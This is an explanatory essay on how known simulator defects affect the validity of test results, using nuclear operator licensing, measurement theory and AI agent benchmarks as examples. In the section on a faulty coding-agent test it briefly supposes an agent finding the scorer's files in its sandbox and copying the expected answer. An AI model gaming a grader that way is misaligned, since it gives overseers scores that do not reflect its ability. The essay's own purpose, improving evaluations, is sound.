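# Validity of test results from simulators with known defects

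## What a simulator test is and what its results are used to claim

A simulator test examines how a person or an AI program performs in an imitation of a real system. A trainee reactor operator might handle a simulated leak in a copy of a control room, a pilot might respond to an engine failure in a flight simulator, and an AI program might repair faulty code on a computer cut off from the internet. Examiners use simulators because they can't stage a reactor accident on demand, and because mistakes in a simulator hurt no one. People who read the results usually want to know how the examinee would perform in the real plant, aircraft or computer network, and they infer this from the examinee's performance in the simulator.

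That inference becomes harder when the examiners know that the simulator has a defect. For example, a display may lag, a pump may deliver too much water, or an automatic marking program may reject a right answer. The question of validity is then which conclusions about the examinee the results still support.

### The parts of a simulator test

A simulator's reference system is the real plant, aircraft or computing environment that it stands for. *Operators' Licenses*, the section of the US Code of Federal Regulations on licensing reactor operators, ties each simulator of the standard type to one "reference plant", the power station that supplies its control-room layout, control arrangement and design data. A newer part of the Code, *General staffing, training, personnel qualifications, and human factors requirements*, describes a simulation facility as a "realistic imitation" of a plant's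 operation and allows the reference to be a design that nobody has built yet. If the plant has not been built, engineers can compare the simulator only with predictions, so their estimate of its errors is partly a guess.

Fidelity is how closely a simulator matches its reference system in a stated respect. The respect must be stated because a simulator can copy every switch on the control panel and still get the coolant temperature wrong. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Simulation facilities* requires enough scope and fidelity for a listed set of operations, rather than an overall grade for realism. It also adds requirements for particular uses. For example, if applicants use a simulator to gain their required experience at the controls, its physics models must match the most recent load of fuel in the real reactor.

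The tested behaviour is the set of actions and judgements that the examiners want the score to reflect. For a reactor operator, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Operating tests* lists thirteen items, and each examination covers a representative sample of them. The items include knowing what the instrument readings signify, handling the controls in normal, abnormal and emergency situations, and working as part of the control-room team. The score is the final number or rating, which in a licensing test is reduced to pass or fail.

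Under the licensing rules, the written examination and the operating test determine whether the applicant "has learned to operate a facility competently and safely", where "facility" means the power station. When an applicant passes, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) draws a conclusion about years of work in a real control room from a few simulator scenarios, a written examination and a walk through the plant.

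It can be wrong in two ways: an examinee who has the skill can fail (a false fail), or one who lacks it can pass (a false pass). The *Assessment Glossary* of the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), a professional body for testing, lists these errors as "false negative" and "false positive". The plainer names are clearer here, because in safety work a "positive" result can equally mean that a test found something wrong. The two errors also have different consequences. An applicant who fails may apply again after two months, with a statement of the extra training received, and must wait six months after a second denial. A false pass helps put someone who cannot do the job at the controls of a reactor.

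### Defects, malfunctions and simplifications

Suppose the water-level gauge on a simulator's panel stays at its normal reading while the simulated level falls. Whether this is a fault in the test depends on its cause.

A known defect is a documented, unintended difference between a simulator and its reference system or its specification, such as a logged gauge error caused by a programming mistake or a worn part. Regulators generally call this a "discrepancy". In the aviation part of the Code of Federal Regulations, the word covers any aspect of a flight simulator that is incorrect with respect to the aircraft, including missing or broken parts that are needed for training or evaluation. The nuclear rules require the company that runs the plant to correct discrepancies and to let the NRC see any performance test failures that are still uncorrected when an operating test is given. (Performance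 tests compare the simulator with the plant.) Theuncorrected-failures requirement suggests that some examinations were expected to take place on simulators with known faults.

When an examiner deliberately freezes a gauge to see whether the candidate will check it against other instruments, the frozen gauge is an inserted malfunction. Real gauges also stick, so a simulator that shows a stuck gauge on command, while every other instrument responds as it would in the plant, accurately simulates a plant with a broken gauge. The nuclear rules require this ability, since an examination simulator must show the expected plant response in accident conditions as well as normal ones.

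A deliberate simplification is a difference from the real plant that the designers chose. For example, a device for practising turbine start-up might have a photograph in place of the level gauge. The NRC can approve such "part-task" and "limited scope" devices for part of an operating test if it finds them suitable. The examiner knows about the difference before writing the scenario and can write one that doesn't involve it.

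Defects, inserted malfunctions and deliberate simplifications are not always easy to separate. If an examiner inserts a coolant leak and the simulated pressure fails to drop, the malfunction is itself defective. A simplification has the same effect as a defect when the scenario reaches something the designers left out. To the candidate, a defective gauge looks identical to one that the examiner froze, but the examiners expect different things in the two cases, so their marking scheme counts different responses as correct.

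### Validity and reliability

Specialists in measurement apply the word "valid" to a conclusion drawn from a test result, although in everyday speech people apply it to the test itself. NCME defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a specific interpretation of scores for a given use. Kane likewise writes in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* that we validate the proposed interpretation and use, not the test or the scores. One result can therefore support one conclusion but not another. For example, if a candidate passes on a simulator whose radiation monitors read far too low, the pass may be good evidence that the candidate can bring a reactor up to power but poor evidence that the candidate can use radiation monitors. Whether the defect makes the result invalid depends on what the result is used to conclude.

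Reliability is a separate property. *Reliability in Educational Measurement* (2026) describes it, broadly, as the extent to which observed scores are consistent over replications of a measurement procedure, such as re-examining a person whose skill has not changed. Nerves or a distracted examiner push scores up one day and down the next, and averaging over more sessions reduces their effect. A defect that is present in every session does not average out. If a gauge sticks at the same point each time, a good operator may fail repeatedly, and the scores will look consistent. NCME calls this systematic error, which consistently raises or lowers scores for reasons unrelated to what the test is for. A wrong answer key has the same effect on a school examination. An intermittent defect also harms reliability, but it leaves some trace in the scores.

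### The same test for an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can run commands, edit files or send messages over many steps. Its simulator is a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that stands in for the real systems the agent would work on. A harness presents the tasks, runs the agent's actions and collects the results. Developers also use the term "agent harness", or "scaffold", for the software that lets the model act. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the model and scaffold together as the thing being evaluated, so the scaffold is not part of the simulator.

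The scorer decides whether an attempt succeeded. It may be a set of software tests, a list of rules or another model. A well-designed scorer inspects the state of the sandbox. If an agent says it has booked a flight, for example, the scorer should check the database for the reservation. When the task is a conversation, such as one with a customer who wants a refund, a second model often plays the customer. This simulated user is as much a part of the simulator as the files and databases, and it can also make errors, such as giving the wrong booking number. Unlike a human examiner in a control room, who can note that a gauge has stuck, an automatic scorer applies only the checks that someone thought to write.

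*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) identifies two places where a test can go wrong. Task validity requires that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the capability in question. Outcome validity requires that the scorer reports success if and only if the agent solved the task. The paper's example of a test that lacks task validity is τ-bench, a customer-service test. Its designers deliberately included some impossible requests, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, to see whether agents would recognise and refuse them. These requests resemble malfunctions inserted into a simulator test. But τ-bench also gave credit to a trivial agent that returned empty responses. With no knowledge of ticketing rules, that agent passed 38% of the tasks, more than an agent built on the language model GPT-4o.

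Sometimes it is unclear whether a test result is an error until someone states the conclusion they draw from it. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task in τ-bench's successor because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better solution than the test allowed for. The fail is false if the test is meant to show whether the model can help customers, but it may be fair if the test is meant to show whether the model keeps to what the airline intended.

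Reliability also matters because the same agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts has only about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75). More attempts give a better estimate of the success rate but don't correct a defect in the test. Anthropic advises that when a leading model fails a task in all of a hundred attempts, a broken task is a more likely explanation than an incapable model.

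### A sticking gauge and a faulty test

Two invented cases show how differently a defect can bear on a pass and on a fail.

A candidate for an operator's licence faces a scenario in which the examiners insert a slow coolant leak. The level gauge has the known defect described earlier and stays at normal, and the candidate starts the emergency pumps several minutes late and fails. The fail does little to show whether the candidate ignored the instruments or watched the gauge closely and believed it. In the real plant, where the gauge works, an operator who watched it closely and believed it would have acted promptly. The fail is still some evidence against the candidate if an alarm and a falling pressure reading also pointed to a leak, because a good operator compares instruments. Even then, it supports the conclusion that the candidate is poor at cross-checking when one display misleads,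 which is narrower than the conclusion the examiners wanted to draw.

Suppose instead that the candidate passes. Because the defect made the job harder, this may be stronger evidence than an ordinary pass, unless the candidate trained on this simulator for a year and everyone there has learned to disregard that gauge. The pass would then partly reflect familiarity with the simulator, and a habit nobody wants in the plant. If the gauge were stuck at a low reading, it would prompt even an inattentive candidate to start the pumps, and the risk would be a false pass.

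The second case is a coding agent asked to write a script that totals a month's sales. It writes a correct script and saves it in its working folder. The scorer checks a different folder, which the instructions never mentioned, finds nothing and records a fail. (Anthropic describes a fault of this kind in Terminal-Bench, a real set of technical tasks for agents.) Nearly every agent that can write the script will fail, as will every agent that can't, so a fail is almost no evidence about programming ability. A pass is decent evidence of skill because the script still had to produce the right total, but the strength of that evidence depends on how the agent found the right folder. It may have guessed from common practice. If it instead found the scorer's files in the sandbox and copied the expected total from them, the pass is no evidence that it can write such a script.

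The faulty gauge gives the candidate false information and so changes what the candidate does, and nobody can work out from the record how the same person would have acted on a correct reading. The faulty test changes the agent's score but not its behaviour, so anyone who kept the script can run it and score it again.

No simulator is exact, so the question is which defects matter. The wrong carpet colour is no reason to set aside an operator's examination, but a level gauge that sticks during a leak is clearly a concern. Most entries in a real fault list are less clear-cut than either of these.

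## When a result from a faulty simulator still supports its conclusion

Suppose a simulator's fault list records that the simulated condenser, the vessel in which used steam turns back into water, loses its vacuum faster than the real one after the turbine stops. The examiners run the slow-leak scenario anyway, this time with a working level gauge, and the candidate passes. They want to conclude that the candidate can recognise a coolant leak and start the emergency pumps in time. The condenser has no obvious part in that task, but that alone is a weak reason to let someone operate a reactor.

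The case for keeping the result rests on five premises:

1. The conclusion names a definite behaviour.
2. The examiners know the extent of the defect.
3. The defect did not touch the cues, controls, plant responses or scoring that the behaviour uses.
4. The candidate did not act differently because of the defect.
5. The records allow someone to check premises 3 and 4.

If all five hold, the pass supports its conclusion as well as it would have on a simulator without the defect. A badly chosen scenario or a lenient examiner would weaken that support equally on either simulator.

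### Objections to the premises

A broad conclusion, such as "this person is a competent operator", depends on nearly every instrument in the simulator, so nearly every defect threatens it. A narrower one, such as "this person recognises a leak and starts the pumps within the time limit", depends on only a few instruments, which engineers can inspect. Kane's *An Argument-based Approach to Validation* (1990) quotes the psychologist Lee Cronbach's advice that validation should start with "a reasonably definite statement of the proposed interpretation".

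Examiners may narrow the conclusion too far after the test, until no defect affects it. "Can start the pumps on a simulator with a bad condenser" is specific and easy to defend, but it is no use to a power station. Kane allows some narrowing. His running example is an algebra test that sorts college students into calculus or a remedial course. The college might also use the test to place students in science courses, then find that its assumptions about how scores relate to performance there are false. It could drop that use and keep the others, because nothing else in the argument depends on it. A licensing body has less freedom because the licence covers the whole job, so examiners must find another way to test whatever they remove from the conclusion.

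The extent of a defect can be hard to determine because a fault list may record only the symptom that somebody noticed. Suppose the simulator, like the plant it copies, has an interlock that stops steam from flowing to the condenser when the vacuum is poor. The reactor coolant then stays hotter than it should and expands, which keeps the level reading up when it should be falling. The condenser fault therefore affects the leak scenario by making the leak harder to see. This casts much more doubt on a fail than on a pass.

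Engineers can look for such links by running the scenario without a candidate and comparing the important readings with records from the plant. Agreement answers the question only for that scenario, and nobody can check every link in every scenario. Kane points out that each check brings in new assumptions, so checking them all would never end. Scientists therefore accept some assumptions without testing them until they have a specific reason for doubt. For instance, a psychologist who measures reaction times trusts the electronic timer without re-examining the physics behind it.

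A known defect is a specific reason for doubt, but people can disagree about how much of the simulator it calls into question. An error in the condenser model is a strong reason to suspect anything that uses the condenser's output, but hardly any reason to suspect the lamp on the pump switch. When engineers can't find the cause of a fault, they can't tell which parts of the simulator it affects.

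Engineers can list the parts of the simulator that the behaviour uses and test each one, but skilled people may rely on cues that nobody thought to list. In the leak scenario, the list would include the obvious cues (a falling level, a falling pressure, an alarm), a control (the pump switch), a plant response (the level recovers once the pumps run) and a scoring rule (the time limit). An experienced operator might first suspect a leak because the pump that tops up the coolant is switching on too often. If the defect affects that pump, it will handicap the experienced operator but not the beginner. Experiments that degrade one simulator feature at a time can uncover some of these unlisted cues.

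A defect can also change what the candidate does without affecting any relevant instrument. A false alarm from the condenser takes attention away from the leak even if the two are unrelated. If the level gauge stuck during the morning session and engineers repaired it over lunch, the candidate may still spend two minutes of the afternoon's leak doubting a correct reading, so the risk of a false fail remains after the repair. Another candidate may have learned to blame the simulator for anything odd, and so ignore a malfunction that the examiners inserted. A third may cross-check every reading far more carefully than usual, and get a false pass if the examiners conclude that the candidate does this habitually in the plant.

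Kane warns that an argument which holds for examinees in general may need adjustment for a particular one, and mentions illness, poor hearing and a noisy environment. The same reasoning applies to a candidate who has just caught an instrument giving a wrong reading. Examiners can reduce the confusion by telling candidates which instruments are faulty and which ones work again, but this also gives hints. A candidate who hears that engineers have just repaired the level gauge may expect a scenario that depends on it.

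No record shows what a candidate would have done on a sound simulator, so examiners have to infer it. Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) lists ways to find out how people arrive at their responses, including asking them to think aloud, tracking their eye movements and timing each part of a task. A recording in which the candidate says "level's dropping, pressure's dropping, that's a leak" is good evidence that the condenser played no part. If the candidate says nothing and then makes a late switch, the recording gives little evidence either way.

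Only candidates who failed have a reason to search the simulator's fault list, and in a list of two hundred entries they can find an excuse for almost any mistake. If examiners investigate only the fails, they will correct some false fails but leave every false pass in place. They can limit this problem by writing down, before the session, which faults could affect which behaviours, and by giving the recording to a reviewer who doesn't know the mark.

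The log must also record the right quantity. If it stores the water level that the simulator calculated instead of the level that the gauge displayed, it won't show that the gauge was stuck. Missing records don't make an unaffected result wrong, but they prevent the examiners from telling it apart from an affected one.

Kane describes the interpretation of a score as an argument no stronger than its weakest links. Lane (1999) quotes later advice by Kane, Crooks and Cohen to give the weakest part the most attention. Here that part will often be the claim about the candidate's conduct, since engineers can measure the error in a gauge but not how doubt about it affects the candidate. The argument can also be weaker than its weakest link. If examiners are 90% sure of each of five independent premises, they should be only 59% sure that all five hold (0.9 to the fifth power).

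### How a defect changes the worth of a pass or a fail

A result can still provide some evidence when a premise fails. In the interlock problem, for example, the candidate who passed did so even though the leak was harder to see. The likelihood ratio measures how strong the remaining evidence is. It is the probability of a result if the examinee has the skill, divided by the probability of that result if the examinee lacks it. A ratio above 1 is evidence of skill, a ratio below 1 is evidence against it, and a ratio of 1 is no evidence either way. Multiplying the odds of skill before the test by the ratio gives the odds afterwards.

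In an invented test, 90% of skilled examinees and 20% of unskilled ones pass. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 4.5 (0.9 ÷ 0.2), and a fail has a likelihood ratio of 0.125 (0.1 ÷ 0.8). If 100 skilled and 100 unskilled people take the test, 110 pass, of whom 90 (82%) are skilled. Of the 90 who fail, 10 (11%) are skilled.

Now suppose that the simulator's computer crashes at random in 30% of attempts, and that the rules count a crash as a fail. The pass rates drop to 63% for skilled people and 14% for unskilled people. Both rates fall by the same proportion, so a pass still has a ratio of 4.5 and is equally strong evidence of skill. But 37% of skilled people and 86% of unskilled people now fail, which changes the ratio for a fail to about 0.43.

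That matters most when the majority of licence candidates are skilled. If 80% of them have the skill, a candidate who fails on the sound simulator has about a 33% chance of having it. On the crashing simulator the chance is 63%, so most of the people who fail can do the job.

A log of the crashes would let the examiners recover the lost information by separating crashed attempts from completed ones. Among people who completed the test, 7 of the 70 skilled and 56 of the 70 unskilled failed. The ratio for those fails is 7 ÷ 56, or 0.125 again, while the ratio for crashed attempts is 1. The figure of 0.43 came from combining fails on completed tests, which are strong evidence that a person is unskilled, with crashes, which are no evidence either way.

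Other defects help the examinee. Suppose the simulated pumps deliver too much water, which turns 30% of fails into passes. The pass rates rise to 93% for skilled people and 44% for unskilled people. A pass now has a likelihood ratio of only about 2.1, because so many unskilled people pass. A fail keeps its ratio of 0.125, because the defect removes the same share of fails from both groups.

A defect that only blocks attempts does not weaken the evidence from a pass, and one that only rescues attempts does not weaken the evidence from a fail. This holds only if the defect affects skilled and unskilled people equally, and it may not. For example, skilled candidates might diagnose the leak with a computer display that often freezes, while most unskilled candidates never open it and the few who pass do so by switching on the pumps at the first alarm. If the defect blocks 50% of skilled attempts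 and 10% of unskilled ones, the pass rates are 45% and 18%, and the ratio for a pass falls to 2.5. If it blocked 80% of skilled attempts, both groups would pass 18% of the time and a pass would be no evidence of skill.

The ratio of the two pass rates falls when unskilled people can pass without going through the broken step. If everyone who passes must go through it, and it stops the same share of them in both groups, the pass rates shrink in proportion and the ratio stays at 4.5, even though skilled people reach the step more often. A scorer that accepts only the ordinary solution can also lower the ratio for AI agents. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 got no credit on the flight-booking task because it used a loophole that a weaker model might never have found.

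A defect can also block unskilled operators more often than skilled ones. If skilled operators detect a stuck gauge by comparing it with other instruments, the defect might block 10% of their attempts and 50% of unskilled operators' attempts. The ratio for a pass would then be 8.1, nearly twice its value on a working simulator.

| What the defect does | Skilled who pass | Unskilled who pass | Ratio for a pass | Ratio for a fail |
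|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defect | 90% | 20% | 4.5 | 0.125 |
| Blocks 30% of attempts at random | 63% | 14% | 4.5 | 0.43 |
| Turns 30% of failures into passes | 93% | 44% | 2.1 | 0.125 |
| Blocks 50% of skilled attempts, 10% of unskilled | 45% | 18% | 2.5 | 0.67 |
| Blocks 10% of skilled attempts, 50% of unskilled | 81% | 10% | 8.1 | 0.21 |

Repeating the test helps if the defect occurs at random on each attempt. Two fails in a row on the crashing simulator then have a combined ratio of about 0.19, provided that the attempts are otherwise independent. But if the defect affects the same 30% of people both times, perhaps because their usual procedure triggers it, the ratio for two fails is about 0.41, and the second attempt adds almost nothing to the evidence from the first.

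Examiners will seldom have rates like these for a listed defect. They could estimate them by testing experienced operators and beginners on the scenario with the defect and again after its repair. Messick thinks that comparing experts with novices can reveal more about what a score means than the more usual study of correlations. Without such a trial, examiners can at least ask whether the defect would cause people who deserve to pass to fail, or people who don't to pass, and whether one group would encounter it more often.

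### Where a defect breaks the chain from score to conclusion

The same drop in a ratio can come from a marking error or from bad physics, and the two need different remedies. Kane's approach helps locate the problem because it divides the reasoning into steps. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments* (2015), a guide to his method for medical educators, traces these steps from a single observation to a final decision. *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer on tests that use simulation, defines the assumptions behind each step.

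Scoring turns the candidate's performance into a mark and assumes that the mark captures the important parts of that performance. This assumption failed when the scorer looked for a coding agent's script in the wrong folder, so the mark could not support any later conclusion about the agent's programming. Rescoring the saved script would correct this step.

Generalisation is the inference from an observed performance to the others that the test could equally well have sampled. Kane observes that people say "John got a 60 on the placement test" without adding that he took it on May 6 in auditorium B and that Professor Jones marked it. People who leave out those details assume that they made no difference. A known defect is a reason to include such a detail, as in "she passed, on a simulator with a faulty condenser". Some defects also force examiners to avoid certain scenarios, which leaves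 them a smaller sample to generalise from than they planned.

Extrapolating from the test to the real plant is a separate step from predicting how a candidate would do if tested again on the same simulator. *Reflections on a framework for validation five years on* (2015), an article from the examination group Cambridge Assessment, makes a similar distinction between what an examination should reveal about the tasks its syllabus might reasonably have produced and what it should reveal about a broader domain beyond them. A defect can weaken one of these inferences without affecting the other. A candidate who always passes on a simulator with pumps that are too strong will probably pass on it again tomorrow, but may still act too late in a plant where the pumps deliver less water.

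Later steps in the argument also depend on earlier ones, but not the reverse. In Kane's algebra example, evidence that the test mostly measures reading would undermine the conclusion about algebra, and with it the conclusion that a student is ready for calculus. If instead the calculus teacher covers the necessary algebra in class, the test is a poor guide to readiness but may still be a good measure of algebra. Similarly, the over-strong pumps weaken the claim that the candidate would act in time in the plant. The recording can still support the narrower claim that the candidate knows the leak procedure, if it shows each step done in the right order.

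Evidence from a simulator that worked properly doesn't automatically apply once the simulator has a defect. A power station might have years of results showing that people who pass its simulator test do well in the control room, but those results came from a working simulator. Shepard, in *Evaluating Test Validity* (1993), quotes Cronbach's view that people validate an interpretation of data from a specified procedure, which includes the conditions of administration. A test on a simulator with a new defect is to that extent a new procedure, and examiners need the five premises to connect it with the old results.

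Messick classifies the damage by its cause. He calls the skill or attribute that a test is supposed to measure a "construct", and names two main threats to measuring it. The first, construct-irrelevant variance, occurs when something other than the skill affects the scores. It may take the form of irrelevant difficulty, which makes scores invalidly low for the people it affects. His example is a test of subject knowledge that demands too much reading. Irrelevant easiness makes scores invalidly high, as when a musician in a sight-reading test already knows the piece. The crashing computer adds irrelevant difficulty, and the over-strong pumps add irrelevant easiness.

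Messick is especially wary of realistic simulations, because people manage complex situations by picking up clues from the context, and some of those clues may have nothing to do with the skill being tested. If a simulator stutters whenever an examiner inserts a malfunction, regular users will learn to look for trouble after a stutter. Some will respond quickly enough to pass only because of the stutter, which would not accompany a real malfunction.

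Construct underrepresentation, the other threat, occurs when the test leaves out an important part of the skill. If the simulated radiation monitors don't work and the examiners write scenarios that avoid them, a candidate who can't use radiation monitors may pass. That is a false pass if the examiners conclude that the candidate can handle every instrument. Messick notes that an omission can also lower scores by denying people a chance to show what they can do. For example, an operator who diagnoses leaks mainly from radiation readings might fail this test.

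It isn't always obvious what counts as irrelevant. Messick calls the matter "tricky and contentious". His example is skill in communicating mathematical ideas, which is arguably irrelevant to mathematical knowledge but is part of a broader ability to use mathematics. Similarly, recognizing that the gauge is stuck is irrelevant to how quickly a candidate acts on correct readings but central to how the candidate copes with failing instruments. This is another reason to specify before the test what conclusion it is meant to support.

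Messick's scheme, as the word "variance" suggests, is concerned with irrelevant differences between people, so it doesn't easily fit a defect that lowers everyone's score by the same ten marks. Such a defect leaves the ranking intact, so it may matter little to someone who only wants to know which of two AI agents is better. But a licensing examination has a fixed pass mark, and the same defect will wrongly fail candidates who should have scored just above it.

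### Whether validity belongs to the test

Kane and Messick both treat validity as a property of what people conclude from scores. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) reject this view in *The Concept of Validity*. They define a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's outcomes. On this definition, validity is a property of the test and doesn't depend on how well anyone argues for it. They criticize validity theory for focusing on epistemology, meaning and correlation instead of on what exists and what causes what.

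The objection is partly right when simulators are faulty. If a scorer looks in the wrong folder, programming skill barely affects the mark, and wording the conclusion carefully won't change that. A persuasive argument can also be wrong, since examiners might convince themselves of all five premises without ever discovering the interlock.

The definition is too coarse for the decision examiners have to make. Skill causes a difference in the pass rate in every row of the table above, so the test always meets the definition. Yet a pass has a ratio of 8.1 in one row and 2.1 in another. A defender could answer that the strength of the evidence is separate from validity. Examiners would then need to assess both, and the definition is only enough to settle validity, which is the easier question.

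The two sides are also closer than they first appear. Borsboom and colleagues define validity relative to an attribute, so for them too a simulator can be valid for one skill and invalid for another. The premises that the defect affected nothing relevant and did not change the candidate's conduct are claims about causes, which are true or false whatever the examiners know. The premise about records concerns the examiners' grounds for believing those claims. If a defect did no harm but the recording is lost, the test may still have measured the skill under the causal definition, but a licensing body has no way to show it. Kane's approach is therefore more useful to the people who have to issue or refuse the licence.

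Specialists still disagree about how to define validity, and Bandalos (2018), in *Measurement Theory and Applications for the Social Sciences*, reports that no definition satisfies every side. Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, defends the definition that NCME shares with two other American professional bodies. For critics who find that definition too broad, she offers Kane's method as a way to decide which evidence a particular use of a test requires.

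Cizek (2015), in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, argues that "validity" has covered both support for what a score means and support for how people use it, and that these two concerns are incompatible. On the simulator with over-strong pumps, for example, a candidate who passes has a 68% chance of being skilled if half of all candidates are skilled. Examiners can accept that figure and still refuse the licence, because another session takes only a few hours, while a false pass could do much more harm.

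## Which features must be accurate for the behaviour being tested

To check whether a defect affected any feature that the tested behaviour relies on, examiners first have to know which features those are. Listing everything in the control room is safe but useless, because no simulator copies everything and most of a control room has no bearing on any one task.

### Physical, functional and psychological fidelity

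*Nuclear Power Plant Simulators for Operator Licensing and Training* (Rankin, Bolton and colleagues, 1984), a report for the NRC, defines physical fidelity as how closely a simulator reproduces the look of the equipment and the feel of its controls. It defines functional fidelity as how closely the simulator reproduces the information the equipment gives and the responses it allows.

A simulator can reproduce the plant's layout without reproducing how the plant responds, or the reverse. A control-room mock-up may consist of full-size photographs of the panels, with every switch in the right place but no moving needles. A desktop simulator might run a good model of the reactor, so that the readings change as they would in the plant, but the operator types commands instead of walking to a panel and turning a handle. A candidate can show on the mock-up that she knows where the pump switch is,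 and on the desktop simulator that she knows when to use it, but neither device shows that she can get to the switch in time during a leak.

Known defects often reduce only one kind of fidelity. For example, a gauge may look right but respond too slowly, or a panel may give correct readings even though its labels are in the wrong typeface.

Psychological fidelity has no settled definition. Rankin and colleagues found that some writers use the term for how real the simulator seems to the trainee, some for physical and functional fidelity combined, and some for how well the simulator exercises the mental skills of the job. They recommend dropping the term. An engineer can't act on the complaint that a simulator "does not feel like the plant" until someone restates it as a difference in appearance or function. They also argue that if appearance and function are both right, the simulator will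 exercise the right mental skills.

That last step is doubtful. The same report lists vigilance, which means watching steady instruments for long periods, among the main characteristics of an operator's job. A candidate in an examination watches the panel closely because they know something is about to go wrong, and even a perfect copy of the panel wouldn't change this. The difference hardly matters if the examiners want to know whether the candidate can diagnose a leak, but it matters a lot if they want to know whether the candidate would notice one during a night shift.

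Most of the experts Rankin and colleagues consulted thought the idea of fidelity was unhelpful or even harmful, because it draws attention to measuring how closely a simulator resembles the real system and away from what the simulator is for. For example, a buyer who orders a "medium fidelity" simulator has told the manufacturer almost nothing. The alternative is to start from the task and work out what it requires.

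### From a task to a list of requirements

The Utility Simulation Facility Group's *Guidance for Development of a Simulation Facility* (1988) sets out one way to decide which features must be accurate. The group was made up of four American power companies that wanted to examine their operators on something other than an exact copy of their own control rooms. They therefore had to show which differences mattered, and they had an interest in finding that few did.

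Their analysts start with the plant's written procedures and divide each one into tasks, such as "determine if the reactor coolant pumps are operating". They divide each task into elements, which are single actions such as reading a pump's speed. For each element they record the cue (the information that prompts the operator to act) and any time limit on getting it. They then specify the instrument's required range, units and accuracy and, where the task depends on it, its physical form.

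How accurate a gauge must be depends on the task it is used for. In the group's example, the cue that a pump is running is a speed above 500 revolutions per minute, with the alarm window dark and no alarm sounding. The display has to cover 0 to 1,200, and the analysts wrote "N/A" under accuracy. That is nearly right, because a gauge that reads 50 too low would still show that a pump turning at 1,100 is running, although it would show a pump turning at 520 as 470, below the threshold. If the task were to notice a pump gradually slowing down, an error that drifted over time could ruin the task.

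Examiners can use the finished analysis to check each defect on a simulator's list. They ask whether the defect alters a cue the examinee needs, a control the examinee uses, how the system then responds, or the timing of any of these. As far as the analysis can show, a defect that alters none of these can remain unrepaired without affecting the test result.

Rankin and colleagues suggest that if an examination never needs a certain display, the display might not have to work, and the simulator might even omit it. However, a candidate who sees a dead display can rule it out, while a real operator has to pick the few useful readings out of hundreds. If the tested behaviour includes knowing where to look, the irrelevant displays are part of the task.

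When a defect affects something on the list, someone has to judge how much it matters. The utility group proposes scoring the defect from 1 to 10 on each of three criteria: its potential to impede the operator's correct response, to lead the operator into error, and to cause confusion. The first score counts for half of the total and the other two for a quarter each. The group suggests leaving the defect in place if the total is 4 or less, and fixing it or finding a way round it if the total is higher.

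The group includes under "confuse" any extra information that helps the operator and would be absent in the plant. Looking for such help is sensible because it causes false passes, but the formula gives it too little weight. A stutter that gives away each malfunction doesn't impede anyone or cause errors, so it scores 1 on both of those criteria and at most 10 on "confuse". The total is then at most 3.25 (0.5 + 0.25 + 2.5). No defect that only helps the candidate can reach the threshold. The group calls the process subjective and leaves the decision to a review team, which could overrule the score. But a team that relied on the formula would repair the defects that cause false fails and keep many of those that cause false passes.

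The group also describes two ways to work around a defect that nobody can fix. Examiners can amend the written procedure to suit the device, or they can station a controller beside the candidate to supply readings that the device can't show. Controllers may give a reading only if the candidate asks for it or the scenario calls for it, and the group warns that prompting may invalidate the test. Even a controller who never prompts changes the behaviour being tested, because a candidate who asks for the pressure shows that she knows it is relevant, but not that she would have noticed it falling.

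### A falling pressure and a slow gauge

In a hypothetical test, examiners want to know whether a candidate recognises a loss of reactor pressure and starts the emergency pumps in time. Normal pressure is 155 bar. An attentive operator notices the fall once the gauge has dropped by 3 bar, an alarm sounds at 145 bar, and the pumps must be running before the pressure reaches 125 bar. After noticing the problem, a competent operator needs 100 seconds to confirm it on other instruments and start the pumps.

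The task analysis lists the pressure gauge and the alarm as cues, the pump switch as the control, and rising pressure as the response that shows the operator the pumps have worked. The time limit depends on how fast the pressure falls. The only relevant defect on the defect list is that the pressure gauge shows every change 40 seconds late. The alarm takes its signal from the simulator's calculated pressure, so it sounds on time.

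The examiners have two scenarios. In the slow leak, the pressure falls by 6 bar a minute, which leaves 300 seconds to start the pumps. In the fast leak, it falls by 15 bar a minute, which leaves 120 seconds.

| Candidate | Pumps start, slow leak (limit 300 s) | Pumps start, fast leak (limit 120 s) |
|---|---|---|
| Watches the gauge, gauge works | 130 s | 112 s |
| Watches the gauge, gauge is 40 s late | 170 s | 140 s |
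| Waits for the alarm, either gauge | 200 s | 140 s |

In the slow leak, everyone passes with either gauge, so the defect doesn't affect the mark. In the fast leak, a candidate who watches a working gauge passes, and one who waits for the alarm fails. With the late gauge, the alarm sounds before the gauge shows anything, so both candidates react to the alarm and fail. A fail in this scenario therefore doesn't show whether a candidate was paying attention.

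Starting the clock when the displayed pressure first falls, 40 seconds after the real leak begins, removes a false fail but creates a false pass. The attentive candidate then takes 100 seconds and passes, as she should. The candidate who waited for the alarm also passes, but would have been too late in the plant.

The response column of the analysis shows another problem, this time with the slow leak, which otherwise looks like the better choice. The gauge reading keeps falling for 40 seconds after the pumps start and the real pressure begins to recover. A candidate who trusts the gauge may decide that the pumps have failed and look for a fault that doesn't exist. The slow leak can still support the conclusion that the candidate starts the pumps in time, but a poor mark for what she did in the next minute would mean very little.

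Engineers using only a general standard might never have noticed that this gauge was late. Rankin and colleagues summarise the functional guidelines in the American Nuclear Society's 1981 standard for simulators. In steady operation, critical readings should be within 2% of the plant's, and less important ones within 10%. In an emergency, readings should move in the same direction as in the plant. The late gauge meets these guidelines because it is exactly right in steady operation and moves in the right direction during a leak.

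### Judging a simulator for licensing examinations

In the early 1980s the NRC paid for a method of deciding whether a simulator was good enough for licensing examinations. Laughery and Carter (1986), in *Nuclear Power Plant Simulation Facility Evaluation Methodology*, explain how they built it and are unusually open about where they guessed. Their method has four steps:

1. Plan the evaluation.
2. Measure the simulator's fidelity against the plant.
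3. Measure how operators perform on the simulator.
4. Monitor the simulator for the rest of its life.

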